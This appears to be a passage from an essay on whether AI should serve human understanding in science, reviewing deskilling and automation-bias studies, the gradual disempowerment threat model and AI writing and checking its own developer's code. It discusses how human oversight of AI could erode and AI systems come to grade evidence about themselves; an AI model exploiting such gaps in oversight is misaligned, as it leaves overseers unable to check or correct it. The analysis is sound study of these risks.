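Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI can break the chain of trust between scientists. She distinguishes trust, which a colleague betrays by faking her data, from mere reliance, such as our reliance on a rope, which can disappoint us but not betray us. Scientists who cannot check each other's work need to trust people who can answer for what they did. This was possible even with complicated instruments, because somebody understood each one and took responsibility for it. Many AI systems compute in ways too fast and complex for anyone to follow, so nobody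 can take responsibility for them in the same way.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Nobody has to understand everything the network learned in training, as long as researchers have tested its reliability for a particular use and others can trust that they tested it properly. Biologists can compare a predicted structure with one measured by X-rays. The chain then does end with people, though their evidence is about the system's track record and not the particular protein.

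Ortmann is right about AlphaFold2, and the objection shows that relying on an opaque system can be rational. But the solution requires people who can run the tests. There may be no such people if nobody can measure the system's answers independently, or if other AI systems design the tests and interpret the results. So this defence of opaque AI still assumes that people understand how to test the system, even if they don't understand how it works.

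Heidari and Mohseni rely on the distinction between reliability and understanding. A patient who defers to a cardiologist can count on other cardiologists to question the advice, but nobody can question a system's advice in this way if no one understands the system. The objection therefore refutes the claim that such dependence is irrational, but it does not refute premise 3.

### AI systems as colleagues

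If a cardiologist's understanding counts because she belongs to the scientific community, AI systems could perhaps belong to it too. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) recommend governing AI as an "epistemic actor rather than a mere instrument". Some of them built Denario, a set of cooperating AI agents that search the literature, write and run code, analyse data and test hypotheses. In one demonstration, Denario worked out by itself which hidden symmetries keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that the human scientist's part in such work can shrink to setting the objective and then prompting and supervising the system.

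Jimenez and colleagues still consider human scientists essential because people create new concepts and recognise which questions matter. Premise 1 rules out that defence. If AI systems could do these things as well, someone who denied that AI understanding counted would need another reason.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that AI systems could become members of the community and premise 4 would still hold, because people pursue science for human ends. Understanding serves those ends by letting a society explain and predict the world it acts on, and dispute claims about it. Understanding that exists only inside an AI system does not let anyone do this. They also note that today's systems have no reputations to lose and that the community cannot sanction them as it can a person, but they do not base their argument on this, since communities have changed their membership rules before.

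Part of this answer is true by definition, because an aim of *human* understanding excludes the understanding of machines. The rest is more persuasive. If an AI colleague willingly explains its results, people who can follow the explanations will understand the results themselves, which meets the aim, while anyone who can't will have to take its word for them. Making the AI a member of the community changes neither outcome. The answer is weaker if AI systems have interests of their own that science ought to serve, a possibility that Heidari and Mohseni set aside. Machine understanding might then be valuable for the machines' sake, but people would still have their own reasons to want to understand.

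### Letting AI choose the questions

An AI system that understood human values perfectly might choose research questions better than people do. As Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge, scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected, and a system that gathered the preferences of millions could improve on this.

Heidari and Mohseni welcome such a system as an adviser but object to giving it the final say. They argue that people partly work out what they care about by arguing over it, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. Even if an AI system could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the voting and the debate before it. Similarly, they want people to set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, to adopt proposals for reasons people can state, and to keep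 real power to reject them. They admit that human decisions can be slow, biased, or captured by narrow interests.

The comparison with elections is convincing for large choices, such as whether to develop ways of extending life or altering human embryos. It is less convincing for the thousands of ordinary decisions that grant panels make in private, because these have little democratic authority to begin with. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices.

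The reply also doesn't support the whole argument, because it shows only that people should decide, and people with full authority can still decide badly about things they do not understand. It supports human understanding only when combined with the point about the sinking delta, that a choice between options nobody can explain is hardly a choice. An AI system that explained the options clearly would make the choice a real one, and so would serve human understanding.

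### Losing understanding to tools

Scientists have always lost some understanding as their tools improved. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. *Scientific slop*, a paper on generative AI in genomics, points out that geneticists no longer read DNA letter by letter, just as astronomers no longer make their own lenses. Science has flourished anyway, so worrying about AI may just be attachment to familiar ways of working.

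Heidari and Mohseni reply that AI differs from earlier tools in two respects. First, when astronomers stopped grinding lenses, the understanding passed to opticians, and an astronomer with a faulty telescope could still find someone to explain it. AI can take over a task without anyone picking up the understanding that goes with it. Second, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism through which people would otherwise find mistakes. *Scientific slop* also argues that AI differs from earlier tools, because it generates hypotheses and interprets results instead of just extending perception or calculation.

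This reply works, but it also narrows the argument. The argument is not a reason to preserve hand calculation, or any other skill that some specialists still have and can teach. The loss that matters occurs when the last people who understood something stop practising and nobody replaces them. A field could automate most of its work without reaching that point, provided it kept enough people who could still examine the work in detail and judge it.

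Even if researchers in a field wanted to limit their use of AI, they might not manage it. *Scientific slop* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on containment rules for their own research. They relaxed the rules within a decade as competition grew. The paper argues that restraint succeeds only when people have a substitute for the technology, when they gain little by defecting, or when regulators can control a single bottleneck, and that AI meets none of these conditions. If so, appeals to researchers to refuse better tools will mostly fail, and people will have to maintain their understanding while using those tools.

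## How relying on AI affects individual skill

Whether people can keep understanding their work while using AI depends partly on how the tools affect each user's skills. Premise 2 of the argument is that people who use AI only for its output will understand less and less. Researchers have started to test this on doctors, programmers and students, usually by letting them work with AI and then taking it away.

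### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Consider a radiologist who reads mammograms with an AI system that flags possible tumours. Relying on the system could cause problems in four ways:

- *Deskilling*: she used to spot faint tumours by herself, and after some years with the system she no longer can.
- *Failure to acquire skill*: her trainee never learns to spot them, because the system has pointed them out since his first day.
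- *Automation bias*: the system labels a scan normal when it shows a cancer, and she accepts the wrong suggestion.
- *Reduced effort*: she looks less carefully because she expects the system to catch whatever she misses.

Each effect needs different evidence. To show deskilling, researchers have to compare a radiologist's unaided work now with her unaided work before she used AI. A trainee has no earlier skill to lose, so they have to compare him with someone who trained without AI. Automation bias appears only when someone is using the system and it is wrong, and it can affect people whose skills are intact. Reduced effort is the hardest to isolate, because a person who has stopped trying can get the same test score as a person who has forgotten how. But a radiologist who has only stopped trying could start looking carefully again right away, which a trainee who never learned could not do.

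David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, drew a related distinction between tools in a 2016 essay for Nautilus. People who practise long enough with an abacus can calculate on an imagined one. Krakauer calls such tools *complementary*. He calls the calculator *competitive*, because people who lose access to it are "no better than when we started". The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a technology ethics institute, adds that they may be worse off than when they started if they have forgotten a skill they once had, such as long multiplication.

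*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) distinguishes tools by what skill people keep when the tool is gone. People who find their way with a map keep some knowledge of the area, while researchers have linked satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. A chatbot can be either kind of tool, depending on whether a student asks it for the answer or asks why her own answer is wrong. Human skill can also grow after AI overtakes it, as it did when Go players improved after programs surpassed them.

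### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres began using an AI system that detects suspected growths during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

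This was an observational study, so something else may have changed over those months. The patients did differ, but one difference should have raised the detection rate, because men, who have more adenomas, made up 38% of patients before and 45% after. A bigger weakness, which Zhou points out, is that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas without having lost any ability, so the study cannot separate deskilling from reduced effort. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

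*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had changed significantly.

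Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement with practice could hide a loss of skill. It also had little data on three of the less experienced doctors, who each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

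Other work even points to a benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better without it than doctors who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in a clinic with AI for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years of extra experience could have hidden a decline.

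The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose skill is weak. The drop in the Polish study may well be real, but it would also have occurred if the doctors had kept their skill and looked less carefully because they were used to AI's help.

### People who are still learning

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers have been able to randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used the Python language but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with Trio. Half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

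Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The 17% loss that Shen and Tamkin describe is therefore in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

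The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why code fails. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix the errors themselves. Shen and Tamkin think those programmers learned to debug by working through these errors.

The averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

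| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
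| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI, and they were not slow. The people who kept sending their errors back to the assistant learned least and took longest. This fits premise 2. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may ask better questions.

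Many people find it hard to resist using AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure that people followed the rules.

Restricting what the AI will do can help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared two kinds of AI help among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a GPT-4 tutor. The researchers gave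 the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but not the answer.

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam in relative terms, with an average mark of about 27% compared with about 32%. Students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher in practice and almost the same in the exam as students without AI. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the students who received them still learned no more than those who had worked from a textbook.

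The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have misled the students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, checks whether exam scores suffered most on the kinds of problem that the chatbot got wrong. Bastani and colleagues concluded from this check and from the students' messages that the main cause was students using the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message was "What is the answer?" Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran a later trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, they likewise think that such tutoring works only if students use it to reason through their mistakes.

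Students who used the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias can affect people who learned their job long before AI arrived. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

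| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners did almost as well as veterans when the AI's suggestion was correct, but much worse when it was wrong. A hospital with a good AI system could therefore lose much of its expertise with hardly any change in its average results. If the system were wrong once in 100 mammograms, for example, and radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing all the veterans with beginners would lower overall accuracy by less than three percentage points. But the radiologists would correct a fifth of the system's mistakes, down from nearly half.

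The experiment was small, and ten correct suggestions in a row may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones. It also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, with no comparison to reading without AI, so it cannot show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone.

Radiologists using AI may miss some cancers because they don't look hard enough. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked where radiologists looked. The median share of cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared the scan. They also looked less often and more briefly at the areas they should have examined. Telling radiologists to be sceptical of the AI's conclusions would not help much if the AI has already affected where they look.

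### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied whether reduced effort continues once the help is gone. They ran three randomized experiments on 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

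| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI removed / never had AI | Skipped: AI removed / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had copied the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, but the reading experiment again found more skipping.

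In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for hints protected their performance.

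These results are not evidence of deskilling, because adults do not forget fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot. Part of the gap may come from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they can do. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and someone with a job or a patient to worry about might well persist. The researchers also tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect might be gone by the next morning, though daily use might strengthen it. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, that raises a similar worry about students' ordinary schoolwork.

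### Which lost skills matter

Most of these studies were short, so they provide limited evidence about premise 2. A programmer who lets an assistant write her first Trio program may learn the library next month when something breaks. A one-hour experiment can show that she learned less in that hour, but only a longer study could show whether she catches up. The colonoscopy trial in Norway ran for more than three years and found no loss.

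Another reply is that the AI systems in these studies were old. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and the Polish centres began using theirs in 2021. Better systems make fewer wrong suggestions, so they should reduce the damage from automation bias. But they are less likely to help people learn, because a more capable system leaves less for its user to work out. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 was given the solutions, which made it close to perfect on those problems, and people still did worse afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require even less from the programmer than a chatbot. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning, though both are now far behind newer systems.

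A deeper objection is that some skills are not worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), a *Newsweek* report, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix it if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Chehade thinks medicine will find similar solutions for AI, as long as people work on them.

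Nobody should preserve a skill just because it was once essential. Surgeons who had never learned the old way of fixing a failed operation could usually still see that it had gone wrong. But when an AI system misses an adenoma, the doctor can notice only if she can spot adenomas herself, which is the skill the system was taking over. Losing this kind of skill is dangerous unless something else, such as an independent system or a later test, can catch the mistake.

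For the argument that AI should serve human understanding, losing a skill matters mainly if people need that skill to check the AI. They mostly don't need to remember a programming library's exact commands for this, because a program with a mistyped command usually stops with an error message. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly for this reason. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to supervise AI-written code. The AI group fell furthest behind in debugging.

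If people could learn to check work without first learning to do it, programmers could leave all the coding to AI and train only as reviewers. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that this is harder than it sounds, because the programmers without AI seem to have become better at finding errors by making and fixing their own. Still, some people who asked the assistant to explain its code did well on the quiz, and teachers could plant errors for students to find. No study here has tested whether reviewers trained this way would catch the mistakes of a system much more capable than they are.

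People may also be bad at judging whether they can still check the AI. The Turkish students who had learned less did not realize it. The radiologists did not get worse when the AI's suggestions were right, so those cases may not have alerted them to a problem. The surest way for doctors or programmers to find out whether they can still check the AI is to do some of the work without it and compare the results.

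## How a community can come to depend on systems it cannot check

A doctor who can no longer check an AI system's work can ask a colleague who still can, unless her colleagues have lost the ability too. A whole profession can lose this ability without anyone having chosen it.

### A loop that feeds itself

Suppose recruits at a transport agency spend their first years marking cracks on photographs of bridges, while senior engineers decide which cracks are dangerous. The agency then buys an AI system that marks cracks better than the recruits do. It hires fewer recruits, so fewer people gain years of experience with cracks. As the senior engineers retire, fewer people can tell whether the system is right to call a crack harmless, so the agency buys a second AI system to check the first. Human reviewers no longer limit the pace, and the agency lets AI plan the repairs too, which leaves recruits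 even less work to learn from.

Each of these decisions is reasonable by itself, and the effect takes years to show. If a country has 900 engineers who can judge cracks and each works for 30 years, about 30 retire every year. If only 10 newcomers a year replace them, there will still be 800 after five years, but only 300 after thirty.

There is some evidence that fields using AI have fewer newcomers. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that research teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of senior scientists differed much less (3.58 compared with 4.01). But this may be because small teams have more use for AI, and junior scientists who used it were more likely than others to later lead projects.

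Training can also shrink before AI is able to do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks AI will soon take over bridge inspection may choose another career, even if the system turns out to be years away. People may also hand checking over to AI while many of them can still do it. Jimenez and colleagues report that AI-generated manuscripts are arriving faster than human reviewers can evaluate them, so journals may turn to AI reviewers to keep up.

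The agency could break the loop by refusing to use AI, but its inspections would be worse. It could have engineers re-inspect a random sample of bridges, but only while it still had engineers who knew how. It is therefore best to break the loop in training. The agency can let AI do the inspections and still pay recruits to mark cracks by hand, then compare their answers with the system's and with what repair crews find inside the concrete. Nobody needs the inspections this practice produces, so it is easy to cut from a budget. It also has to start while the senior engineers are still there to teach.

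The loop does less harm where results quickly show whether the system was right. Meteorologists who forgot how to forecast would still find out the next day whether the AI's forecast had been correct. But if a system wrongly classifies a crack as harmless, the error may go unnoticed for decades.

### Illusions of understanding

People caught in such a loop may believe that they understand their field as well as ever. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe how this can happen in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024). According to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*, they went through about 100 papers, books and other documents and identified several illusions that can lead researchers to trust AI too much. Three stand out:

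- *The illusion of explanatory depth* is mistaking the knowledge an AI system supplies for one's own. A biologist whose model predicts which drugs will bind to a protein may feel that she understands binding, until a colleague changes the drug slightly and asks her to predict the effect without the model.
- *The illusion of exploratory breadth* is believing that one has considered every hypothesis, when one has considered only those that AI can test. The website Huxley gives the example of using AI to model human behaviour. Psychologists might simulate how people answer a questionnaire but not how they treat a crying stranger, and gradually stop studying what they cannot simulate.
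- *The illusion of objectivity* is believing that an AI tool has no standpoint. A funding agency might use AI to rank applications because it wants to avoid reviewers' prejudices. If the system learned from the agency's past decisions, it will favour the kinds of project that the agency used to fund.

Messeri and Crockett warn about these illusions but do not measure how often scientists who use AI fall for them. The case of the Turkish students, who learned less with a chatbot but did not realize it, suggests that the first illusion is real. An exam revealed the problem for those students, but there is no such exam for a scientific field.

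A field is more likely to notice its blind spots if its members approach problems differently. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Yale University's account of the paper, Crockett says that replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo progress toward bringing more perspectives into science.

### Whether AI narrows research

Hao and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on whether scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its classifications largely matched those of human experts. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

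Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map where papers on similar subjects sit close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how much of the map each batch covered. The AI papers typically covered 4.63% less, and the gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists seem to have used AI mainly where data were plentiful, which would explain why the AI papers cluster.

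Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI. They call this "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on a popular topic without engaging much with each other. This may matter more for understanding than the small difference in coverage, because a community understands something together only if its members question and build on each other's work.

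These correlations do not show that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists with large datasets may be more likely both to use AI and to work on crowded subjects. The correlations also do not show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of subjects than it would have without AI. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, and fewer than one in a hundred used it, so the rest of science could have been unaffected. Most of their evidence also predates language models, and their results for the newest systems are preliminary.

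Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel on average, both in what they studied and in how they combined existing ideas. Papers that adapted AI to their own field were especially likely to study something new. The opposing results could both be right, because each paper can be new in some respect while the papers as a group cluster more closely.

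Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found this pattern in an experiment they published in *Science Advances* in 2024 under the title *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave a random subset of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but these stories were also more similar to each other. Because they chose at random who received the ideas, Doshi and Hauser could conclude that the ideas caused the similarity. Still, all the ideas came from one model, and writing a short story is very different from doing research.

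### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from research to society. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without their work. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and one that depends on human soldiers and officials has to be careful what it orders, because they can refuse.

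Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes need their people less, so they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues fear that any state could become like this if AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits supplied most of the state's revenue, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. An obvious remedy, using those taxes to give everyone an income, would make people rely on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

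If this is right, the loop will be harder to break, because someone has to pay for training that the work no longer requires. Governments have paid for much of people's education, partly because their economies needed the graduates.

An Alignment Forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that AI systems which faithfully served their owners would make those owners richer, concentrating power in a few people without taking it from humanity as a whole. It is hard to see how the leaders of governments and AI companies could lose control if honest AI advisers were warning them. The post also suggests that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Because the change would be gradual, people could deal with problems as they appeared, with help from better AI than they have now.

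The objection about ownership counts against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to most people, who own very little. Its strength also depends on what "aligned" means. AI systems that did what their owners wanted could still let companies and states gradually stop serving everyone else's interests.

The advice to wait and respond later is less convincing because it assumes that people will recognise problems when they arise. They could ask their AI advisers, but they would need a way to know that the advisers were honest and right.

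Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who would fight back. People respond to what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, people who expected to lose their influence might organise against AI long before they lost it. Jedlička is right that this decline is not inevitable, but resistance is more likely to succeed early, because a strike has little force once AI can do the strikers' work.

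### AI that helps build AI

AI companies are a good place to look for the loop because their engineers use their own products heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on Anthropic's stock market filing, put the share at 90%, though the two figures may not count exactly the same code.

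Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from none in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

People cannot easily check this much work. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. If reading code carefully takes a quarter as long as writing it, reading eight times as much would take twice as long as writing the original amount did. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

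A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past failures of its chatbot website. Handing some of the checking to AI has therefore improved it, even though doing so is also a step in the loop. Claude also judges some of the evidence about itself. A Claude model decides whether each of Claude's attempts at a coding task worked, and Anthropic's figures for Claude's success rate come from those decisions.

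It is much less clear what the engineers still understand. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, and about as easy for another engineer to understand and build on. But readable code helps engineers understand a system only if they read it. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These individual remarks do not show how common the experience is.

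Anthropic's researchers still seem to have judgment that Claude lacks. The company looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A Claude model again judged which choice was better.

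People also supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. According to data on Anthropic's coding agent summarised by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often. It is unclear from the number of interruptions whether they have learned when to step in or are missing problems that they would have caught by checking each action.

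Many of the engineers who supervise Claude today learned their trade by writing code themselves. Their successors may never write code, so the present engineers' success is weak evidence that the next generation will be able to check Claude's work. Anthropic plans to regularly publish measures of Claude's share of the work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A more direct test of human understanding would be to pick recent code changes at random, plant errors in some of them, and ask the engineers responsible to explain the code and find the errors without Claude's help.

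## Systems built to model the world without acting in it

Anthropic's engineers supervise thousands of agents that work faster than people can check them. Some alignment researchers have proposed advanced AI that would not act at all. It would build a model of the world, and people would learn from the model and decide for themselves what to do. These researchers mainly want to make AI safer, but their proposals also bear on human understanding, because such a system would mainly produce knowledge.

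### Agents, oracles and microscopes

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, calls one version of the idea *microscope AI*. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post he wrote after long discussions with Olah, who was then at OpenAI. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation. Researchers would train a network to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide how to act. They would not need the network's predictions beyond training.

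Olah uses Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from an oracle. As an oracle, it translates the sentence it is given, and users have to come back for each new one. To translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about how languages work, but users never see most of this knowledge. A microscope would give them access to all of it. An agent that could translate would also act on what it read.

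| Kind of system | An example involving Japanese | What people end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Told to reach a deal with a supplier in Osaka, it writes the emails, negotiates and signs | A deal |
| Oracle | Given a letter from the supplier, it returns the letter in English | A translated letter |
| Microscope | Linguists search the network for the regularities it relies on to translate | Knowledge of how the two languages correspond |

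People can learn from an oracle's answers or just use them. A microscope supplies no answers to copy, so its users have to learn something unless, as Hubinger allows, an automated process acts on the findings and nobody needs to read them.

Olah had earlier compared pictures of a network's inner workings to the view through a telescope. People learn something about the telescope, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. The team that traced high cardiac risk scores to a slurred R wave used a network this way on a small scale, to learn about hearts. Microscope AI would do the same with networks that had learned about almost everything.

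### Scientist AI

With microscope AI, people have to extract the knowledge from a network's weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would put much of its knowledge into words from the start. Yoshua Bengio, who helped make modern neural networks work, calls the design *Scientist AI*. Its *world model* generates theories of cause and effect to explain the data, and its *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories.

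Suppose a town wants to treat its water with a new chemical and asks whether this would harm anyone. By one theory, the chemical breaks down in the pipes and the chance of harm is 0.01. By another, it builds up in the body and the chance is 0.40. On the evidence so far, the first theory has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The inference machine would combine them with this formula, in which the upright bar means "given":

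P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The chance of harm is therefore 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127, or about one in eight. A system that used only the more likely theory would have reported one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training allows this overconfidence, because a network that represents only one of several equally good explanations scores as well as a network that represents them all.

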